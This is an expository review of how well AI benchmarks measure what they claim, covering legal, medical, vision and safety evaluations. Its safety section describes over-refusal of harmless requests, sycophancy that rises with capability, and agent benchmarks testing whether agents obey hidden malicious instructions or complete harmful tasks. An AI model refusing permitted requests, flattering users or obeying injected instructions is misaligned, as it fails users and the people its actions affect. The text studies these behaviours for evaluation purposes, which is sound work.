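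Test format is a plausible source of a common factor across tasks, because suites often repeat it. Seven of GLUE's tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this favours designs that can process both texts together, whether or not they represent language better. Such a design would raise scores on all seven tasks, and the gain would appear in a factor analysis as part of the common factor.

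The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate even when there is no general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about $25/50 = 0.5$. Factor analysis would find a strong common factor, but that factor would reflect the overlap between tests rather than a single ability in the test-taker.

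Analyzing existing benchmarks can't reveal anything about an ability that none of them tests. In the one-factor equation, a benchmark's loading comes from its correlations with the others, so the loading of an untested ability can't be estimated. If no suite tests whether a model asks for help when it should, the loading of that ability could be 0.9, zero or negative, and the data would look the same. A factor from a suite of exam questions is therefore general only across exam questions. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their three factors depend on the tasks in HELM and that other abilities may need new kinds of task.

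The subjects covered by popular benchmarks make this a practical concern. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the five benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning that developers cite most often. It concludes that all five concentrate heavily on science, technology and mathematics. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. MMLU is more balanced, with a third of its questions in science, technology and mathematics. But even the more balanced benchmarks consist mainly of questions with short answers that a program can mark.

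### Which benchmarks developers display

Outside research papers, the suite most people see is the set of results a company selects when it announces a new model. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, but the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16.0%.

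A developer who leaves a benchmark out of an announcement gives it a weight of zero, and can do so after seeing the scores. In the invented example above, the makers of A, B and C could each truthfully announce a first place. Chance alone can produce enough wins for an impressive chart. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and a coin toss decides the winner of each. Each developer then has a 94% chance of winning at least seven.

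The counts do not prove that developers select results in this way. The 139 releases included image, audio and video models as well as text models, and a company that makes only text models has no use for a video benchmark. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents in which companies often report more results. They interpret the selections as a way of telling a story of progress. That fits the data, but a company might also highlight unusual benchmarks because it built the model for an unusual purpose. Whatever the motive, a reader comparing two announcements will often find few scores on the same benchmarks.

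Developers also increasingly write the tests. In 36 cases, a company highlighted its model's results on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created, and more than half of these benchmarks dated from 2025. A developer may know best what its model is for, but it also chooses the tasks and can see the results before anyone else.

Known faults seem to have had little effect on a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

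AI companies also give different names to the ability that a benchmark tests. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, xAI has moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba has sometimes listed it under "text". The scores may not show which label is right, because a study of 56 benchmarks found that capability labels are hard to distinguish using the results.

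## Testing systems on the task they will be used for

A buyer who knows exactly what a model is for can often avoid arguing about what a benchmark measures. A software company that can try the model on its own bugs doesn't need to decide whether LiveCodeBench tests coding or reasoning. Raji and colleagues recommend testing systems on concrete tasks in a stated context, but they don't list what a description of such a task must contain. It needs at least the use, the users, the data the system will receive, the consequences of each kind of error, and how well the system must perform before somebody will start using it.

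### From a benchmark claim to a stated task

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example. A developer reports that a model scored highly on a legal reasoning test, which supplies the legal materials with each question and compares the model's answer with a reference answer. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering a product, built on this model, that searches a legal database and drafts one-page research memos. "The model is good at legal reasoning" is too vague for the lawyers to act on, so they specify a task.

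| Part of the task | What the law firm states |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafting memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable, or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable |
| Users | The firm's lawyers, who check every memo line by line before it leaves the firm |
| Data | Requests from the firm's own files, in English, about Ontario law, with the relevant dates and facts |
| Cost of errors | A memo is defective if a citation leads nowhere, a source does not support the point, or a binding authority is missing. If even one dead citation survives review, the firm will not use the product for that kind of request |
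| Threshold | 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective |

The firm tests the model, database, prompts and reviewing lawyers together, and changes none of them during the test. Two lawyers list the authorities each memo should cite before anyone sees what the product found, because seeing its results might bias the reference answers towards them.

The firm tests 200 requests of each type. It also repeats each request with irrelevant but similar-looking cases added to the search results. To apply its threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the defect rate. If $x$ of $n$ memos are defective, the bound is the rate $p$ at which so few defects would occur only 5% of the time:

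$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05 .$$

For one defective memo in 200, $p$ is 2.35%. Reynolds's invented results are as follows.

| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Claim of under 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
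| Reasonable notice | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

The product is good enough for one kind of employment law question but not for another, and a single score for legal reasoning could not show that difference. One more defective memo in 200 would change a verdict from "supported" to "unresolved". None of the reviewed termination memos contained a dead citation, but by the same formula the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

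The firm, rather than any test, sets the 3% threshold. Like the clinic that wanted to sort patients' messages, the firm still has to compare the product with alternatives, such as using it only to suggest searches.

### Designed test suites and results split by group

In an ordinary test set, each kind of case appears about as often as it does in the source of the data, so rare kinds barely affect the score. Raji and colleagues recommend test suites, in which the designer decides which kinds of case to include and writes enough of each. One of their examples is CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) describe in *Beyond Accuracy*. A tester lists the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. For a program that labels text as positive or negative, they could be:

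- A minimum functionality test, made of simple sentences with known answers. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not come out as negative.
- An invariance test, in which a change should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional test, in which a change should move the answer a certain way. Adding an insult to a message about an airline should not make the message more positive.

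Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The products mostly failed on sentences like the one about the plane, where the negation comes at the end. In a separate experiment, language specialists who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults.

As with GLUE's diagnostic set, failures on a test suite do not show how often a system would fail in use. A company that sorts customer complaints would still have to count how many complaints have the negation at the end.

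Raji and colleagues also want results reported separately for different groups of people. Their main example is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that darker-skinned women made up a substantial part of the test.

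| Company | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The overall figure depends heavily on who is in the test. If 5% of the photographs had shown darker-skinned women and the rest lighter-skinned men, IBM's overall error rate would have been

$$0.05 \times 34.7\% + 0.95 \times 0.3\% \approx 2.0\%,$$

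and a buyer would have had no hint of the problem. The method works only for groups that somebody thought to label, and each group needs enough photographs for its own error rate to be reliable.

### ImageNet models on practical tasks

These methods would matter less if the leading models on general benchmarks also led on practical tasks. A 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues suggested that they do, but all 12 of its other datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 ImageNet models on six sets of pictures collected for practical purposes rather than taken from the web.

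The models ranged from AlexNet, with 57% accuracy on ImageNet, to newer ones with 83%. Across the whole range, models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the practical tasks, but there was little relationship among models above 70%. The last column gives the average gain on each task, in points out of 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ImageNet point |
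|---|---|---|
| Naming animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grading eye damage caused by diabetes | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Identifying land use from satellite pictures | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Leaving out the weaker models usually lowers a correlation because the remaining scores are closer together. But it should not shrink the gains in the last column, and most of those are tiny.

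A task could also show no gain because every model is already near the limit. That probably explains the satellite pictures, where all the models above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. It does not explain the eye pictures, which came from a public competition, because the models there had room to improve. On the competition's scale, where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians, the winning team scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues gained at least 0.03 by training on more data, on larger pictures and on pictures with altered colours and shapes. With these changes, the small network ResNet-50 scored 0.896, while the much larger ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

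How well progress on ImageNet appears to carry over also depends on the metric. On the melanoma task, ImageNet accuracy predicted plain accuracy better than it predicted the competition's official metric, which measures how well a model ranks malignant spots above harmless ones. Plain accuracy is misleading on this task because only 8.8% of the pictures showed a malignant spot.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) found a similar pattern with 46 newer models and nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the models' average scores on these tasks. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was 0.42, with a wide 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.65.

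Stevens concludes that ImageNet picks the worse of two such models about 30% of the time. He calculates this with the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho)$, which is correct for Kendall's rank correlation, but the correlation he reports is Spearman's. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.42 implies an error rate of about 36%, so ImageNet is probably a somewhat worse guide than Stevens claims.

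ImageNet accuracy is still of some use for predicting performance on the ecology tasks. Among the leading models of each family, SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest average on the ecology tasks. But ImageNet accuracy would mislead somebody choosing between AIMv2 and BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures of living things, because AIMv2 scores 6.7 points higher on ImageNet and 4.8 points lower on the ecology tasks. Stevens trained only a simple classifier on top of each model, so the differences might be smaller if the models themselves were retrained.

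### Members of the public using models for medical decisions

The practical image tasks still test a model alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person uses one. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

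The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
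|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants in all three groups that used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

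The middle column helps to locate the failure. Models mentioned a relevant condition much less often when they depended on a participant's description, and about half of the relevant conditions they did mention were missing from participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad.

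To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. Raji and colleagues recommend this kind of error analysis because it can reveal faults that a metric misses. In 16 of the 30, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of these. Some models focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

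Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common each fault is, but the faults seem to need different remedies. A model that asked better questions would help when information is missing, but not when a person ignores the right answer after receiving it.

Scores on a medical benchmark did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly exceeded the 60% pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave correct answers.

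Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient did not work well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios. They were also too consistent. When they chose an action, their attempts were either all right or all wrong in 26 of 30 cases.

The trial is a limited guide to current practice because its participants were not ill and used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether people would get better results from them. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to name a relevant one than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. This may exaggerate the gap between models and people, but it cannot explain why people with a model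 did no better than people without one.

### Legal research tools

Some companies infer a product's reliability from how they built it, without using a benchmark. In 2023 and 2024, several sellers of legal research tools claimed their tools avoided "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. These tools search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

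In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions they had written. They registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often, but the tools still fell far short of their vendors' claims to avoid hallucinations.

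The dispute depends partly on what the sellers had promised. A claim about links may be true of an answer that gets the law wrong, because the link can still open a real case. In a preliminary trial, LexisNexis's tool relied on the standard for abortion laws from *Casey*, a genuine Supreme Court decision that the court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who relied on that answer would be wrong about the law.

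A single error rate would also have hidden a difference between the tools. LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 42%. A second Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and hallucinated on at least 17%. If no answer was counted as both incomplete and hallucinated, at least two in five of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Whether a refusal is better than a wrong answer depends on how much time the lawyer has and how carefully someone will check the answer.

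Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to find weaknesses, so the hallucination rates they found are not estimates of what a lawyer would see in ordinary work. The law firm in Reynolds's example could learn from the study which errors to look for, but it would have to measure how often they occur on its own requests.

### Tests built from paid work

Newer benchmarks are designed to include some of this context in a test that anyone can run. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, consists of tasks from 44 occupations, written by people who have worked in them. A model receives a request and any files it needs, and produces something like a spreadsheet or a legal brief. Experts then compare the result with a professional's, without knowing which is which. At release, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

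A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, made from 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed, such as animations and architectural designs. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI system's work. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Both results describe systems from 2025, and OpenAI had reported about 71% on GDPval for a newer model by that December. But the original gap shows how much the definition of "work" matters, since somebody could have quoted either figure as the share of professional work that AI could do. GDPval mostly uses self-contained assignments, and graders choose the better of two results. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, often longer ones, and graders decide whether the result is good enough.

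*BIABench* (2026) applies the idea to a single field, biological image analysis. Each of its 16 tasks is rebuilt from a published study. An AI system gets the study's raw images and a biologist's instruction and has to produce the measurement that the study reported. The benchmark scores this result and also uses a second model to check the system's code, figures and report against a list of requirements, because a correct number can come from an analysis that no biologist would accept.

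These tests still leave out much of what the law firm wrote down. Their tasks rarely require a system to find out what a client wants, because GDPval allows one attempt and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on talking to the client. An average over many tasks also does not reflect how much a particular mistake would harm a particular user. An accountant's error might cause brief embarrassment or lead to a fine, and nobody at GDPval can know which.

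### Joining a benchmark study to a field study

Reynolds shows why combining a good benchmark score with a good field study to argue that a product is reliable can fail, even if both studies are sound. Suppose that a model answers 90% of a legal benchmark's questions correctly, and that lawyers reviewing an application's drafts catch 99% of the invented citations. If the application fails to find a binding case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers' instructions do not require a fresh search, a fifth of the final memos can still be defective. Neither study measured this failure, because the benchmark supplied the legal materials and the lawyers checked only for invented citations.

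Two studies can be joined only if the second starts from what the first established. Reynolds compares the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period in each, because two studies can differ on all five even if both have "legal work" in their titles.

Matching studies can still combine badly. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether its draft is defective and $Z$ whether the memo is still defective after review. Then

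$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d,\, B)\; P(D=d \mid B).$$

A benchmark study may estimate how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, $P(D \mid B)$. A study of reviewers may estimate how often a defect survives review, $P(Z \mid D)$, but only as an average over systems. The formula requires the survival rate for defects from systems with the given score.

A higher-scoring system can leave more defects after review if its mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose that a high-scoring system produces 10 defective memo drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one produces 40. The low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 39 of its 40 defective drafts. The high-scoring system mostly leaves out a relevant case, and reviewers catch only six of its 10. Four defective drafts survive from the high-scoring system and one from the low-scoring one.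 Applying the reviewers' overall catch rate of 90% (45 of 50) to both systems would have predicted one and four. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible wherever better systems make less obvious mistakes.

Reynolds distinguishes this kind of chain, which he calls composition, from two other relations between studies. In convergence, separate studies support the same claim, as when a benchmark and an expert's assessment both suggest that a model reasons well. In replacement, direct evidence makes the benchmark unnecessary. The Ontario firm's study is an example of replacement because it would justify the same decision without the benchmark.

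The firm's study does not validate the benchmark either. It tested one product on 400 requests, and that product's single benchmark score cannot explain why some memos failed and others did not. Testing whether the score predicts defects would require running several systems on the same requests. Fang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ImageNet, with 19 models.

Reynolds acknowledges that Kane's approach to validity already requires support for every assumption in an argument, but adds a procedure for finding the missing assumptions when the evidence comes from different people. Evidence about AI is often divided this way, because a developer can see how a model did on a benchmark but only the law firm can see what its lawyers miss.

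### Objections and replies

Testing in context can be expensive. The Ontario firm needs two lawyers to prepare reference answers for 400 requests and others to review 800 drafts. Reynolds replies that a smaller study can be enough to justify more limited use, such as a trial period in which lawyers run the product alongside their normal work without relying on it. That is reasonable, but it may leave a small firm with little it can safely do.

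The cost also varies more than the objection implies. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. Where labelled data already exist, as in ecology, a program can test a new model within hours.

Results from testing in context also go out of date quickly. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released much stronger models. Reynolds points out that when a new model appears, the task description, the reference answers and the scoring rules can be reused, and only the evidence that depended on the old model needs replacing. For the medical trial, however, that means recruiting new people, since simulated participants proved a poor substitute. General benchmarks also go out of date, as models passed GLUE's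 estimate of human performance about a year after its release.

Another objection is that detailed results make systems hard to compare. Raji and colleagues accept this for methods such as error analysis and call it "a feature", because they want researchers to learn how systems fail rather than choose the best one. This reply will not satisfy a hospital that has to buy one product. A better reply is that testing in context often does allow comparison. Buolamwini and Gebru compared three companies' programs on the same faces, and Magesh and colleagues compared four systems on the same questions. It is still hard to compare a legal tool with a medical one, but few buyers need to.

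The most serious objection is that a general-purpose model has far more uses than anyone can test. But some evidence carries over from one use to another. Fang and colleagues found that, for every dataset except the satellite pictures, they could predict a model's accuracy better from its ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other practical datasets than from ImageNet accuracy alone. A varied set of practical tasks could therefore be a better first filter than ImageNet, although six datasets are too few to establish how widely such predictions hold.

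Reynolds would have developers publish detailed results and announce changes to their models, while each organisation that uses a model tests it on its own task. This suits law firms and hospitals, but a person who types symptoms into a chatbot at home has no organisation to run the test. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test such a system with real users before offering it to the public. Developers would have to choose which uses to test, and many uses of a chatbot that answers any question would remain untested.

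## What a benchmark suite can and cannot show about safety

Safety benchmarks check whether a model does something harmful, and developers use them to try to cover some uses that other benchmarks don't test. A typical one sends the model several hundred requests for help with crimes, weapons or harassment and reports the share it refuses. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers may infer from a good score that the model is safe. That inference needs the same kind of support as the inference from a GLUE score to understanding English, but a mistake can do more harm. Someone who overrates a model's safety may lose time or money, as they might from overrating how well it reads, and may also harm people who never chose to use it.

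### Benchmarks with the same safety label

If several benchmarks all measure refusal, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen covered four capabilities, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts. Benchmark makers use many different descriptions for what they measure, so the team grouped similar descriptions under one label. For instance, the label "safety detection" covered both a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities".

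The team dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings it did not trust. On four of them, including BoolQ from SuperGLUE, the best model was hardly better than the median one. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

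The team calculated the rank correlation across models for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently produced similar rankings. Among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection or bias, the correlations varied widely and were often near or below zero. When two bias benchmarks have a correlation of zero, a model's rank on one does not predict its rank on the other, so a buyer looking for the least biased model could choose a different model depending on the benchmark.

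Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answers to individual questions, which they could analyse for 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers in two ways, giving each model either one hidden trait for both benchmarks or a separate trait for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among benchmarks with the same label, separate traits improved the score by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, but the difference suggests that safety benchmarks with the same label have less in common than capability benchmarks with the same label.

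Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Except for summarisation, they rank models about as consistently across labels as within them, so the results give little reason to treat "reasoning" and "knowledge" as separate abilities. Many safety labels therefore have poor convergent validity, while most capability labels have poor discriminant validity.

The way a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model to judge free-form answers produced similar rankings. In an analysis that separated these from all other benchmarks, sharing this scoring method predicted agreement, but sharing a label no longer did. Bias tests also grouped by how they were designed, as a benchmark's tests for gender bias and racial bias agreed better with each other than gender bias tests from different benchmarks did.

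BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, is the clearest example of a benchmark that may not measure what its label says. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The average absolute correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than that between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company could therefore report less bias after an update that only improved its model's reasoning.

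The test does not establish that BBQ measures reasoning in particular. Scores on most capability benchmarks rise and fall together, and the team did not remove this common factor, so BBQ accuracy may follow general ability. That would still be a problem for anyone who uses the score to measure bias.

Weak agreement also doesn't prove that the other benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns and which combines five signs that need not be correlated. Bias may likewise consist of several separate tendencies, in which case good tests of each could disagree. No single test could then measure bias as a whole, and a combined score would depend on its weights, as GLUE's does.

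Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks show that safety labels can work. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model loses marks for refusing them. Researchers introduced them because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on a refusal benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to have lower over-refusal scores, as one would expect if caution drives both. A buyer who sees both scores can notice excessive caution that the refusal score alone would reward.

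### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether progress on safety benchmarks is separate from general progress in AI. The term "safetywashing" means presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, see its scores rise on all benchmarks, and credit the higher safety score to safety research.

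To measure this, they took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks and put all scores on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If $B$ is the table of scores, with one row per model, and $PC_1$ holds the weights, then

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i .$$

A single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' capability results. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the benchmarks scored so that higher always meant safer.

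Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. On MT-Bench, a language model marks answers to 80 multi-part questions. On Chatbot Arena, people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Their correlations with the capability score were 0.79 and 0.62, while capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Their correlations with the computation used in training were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.62.

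These results are not very surprising, because people prefer competent answers. They count against the claims of companies that call such scores evidence of safety, but they have little bearing on benchmarks built around specific harms. Across all the areas they studied, Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability. The correlation was weak for bias benchmarks, and more capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

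Desai and colleagues later found both patterns in a newer and larger set of models. Scores on ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with scores on capability benchmarks than with one another. Scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour, a category that includes sycophancy and weapons knowledge, fell sharply as capability rose. The average score on a suite with both kinds of benchmark can therefore stay level while a model gets better at moral questions and more useful to someone building a weapon.

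A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be meaningful. A model that knows more about medicine will probably give less dangerous advice about drug doses, which benefits patients whether or not the developer did any safety research. But such a score adds little information beyond the capability score, and it is poor evidence that a particular safety technique worked.

Ren and colleagues want safety research to focus on properties that would not improve anyway as models become more capable. This is a view about how to direct research effort, and it does not follow from the correlations. They also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned random scores, for example, would be useless even though its correlation with capability would be near zero.

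### Four safety benchmarks for agents

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on one safety score in place of another. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. R-Judge has a model label records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

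R-Judge's main metric is F1, which GLUE also uses. If $P$ is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct (precision) and $R$ is the share of unsafe records that the model finds (recall), then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

Suppose a program labels every record unsafe without reading it. It finds all the unsafe records, so $R = 1$. If a proportion $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, the same proportion of its labels are correct, so $P = \pi$. Its score is

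$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} .$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of $1.054/1.527 \approx 0.690$. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Very different models can also get almost the same F1 score. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, and its average accuracy on the two kinds of record was 76%, so it must have found about 55% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B labelled nearly everything unsafe, so it found practically all of the unsafe records but recognised only 4% of the safe ones. Its F1 also works out at about 0.70. If used to monitor an agent, Llama-3.1-8B would raise an alarm for almost every action, while o3-mini would raise few false alarms but miss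 almost half of the unsafe records.

Balanced accuracy, the average of a program's accuracies on the two kinds of record, avoids this problem because a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

In Wang and colleagues' results, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranked the same 18 models differently. All scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not done |
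|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 (highest) | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 (highest) | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (lowest) | 0.32 | 0.89 (highest) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 (lowest) | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 (joint lowest) |

Disagreement does not invalidate any of the three tests, since each measures a different behaviour. But which model is safest depends on the danger the developer has in mind. For example, an agent that reads emails from strangers needs to resist hidden instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B is among the worst of the 18 models on that test.

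Llama-3.1-8B's first place on AgentHarm is ambiguous as well. The benchmark scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. A weak model can do well because it refuses or because it is incompetent, and only refusal is a reason to expect its successor to be safe.

The same study shows how small samples can mislead. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

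Eighteen models is a small sample, and removing one company's models moved the correlation to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on which company was removed. The team ran each model once per benchmark, had AgentDojo results for only five models, and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so it calls the whole analysis exploratory. The F1 calculation does not depend on the sample of models, and the table simply records how these models ranked, but the correlations may not hold for other models.

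### Rare failures and a million uses a day

Suppose a model passes every test in a suite. The failure rate in use could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not occur in a limited number of tests. If each test has an independent chance $p$ of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. As in the Ontario law firm's test of memos, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

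$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

For a model with a million uses a day, the bound works out as follows.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
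| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the last column implies, or even zero. But 1,000 prompts without a failure are too few, by a factor of 3,000, to be evidence that failures are rarer than one a day.

The bound is weaker for each individual hazard. If the 1,000 prompts cover ten hazards equally, a clean result on the 100 prompts about suicide is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% for that hazard. Averages can also hide observed failures. A model that fails on ten of 10,000 prompts passes 99.9% of them, but if all ten failures are among 100 prompts about poisons, it fails on 10% of those.

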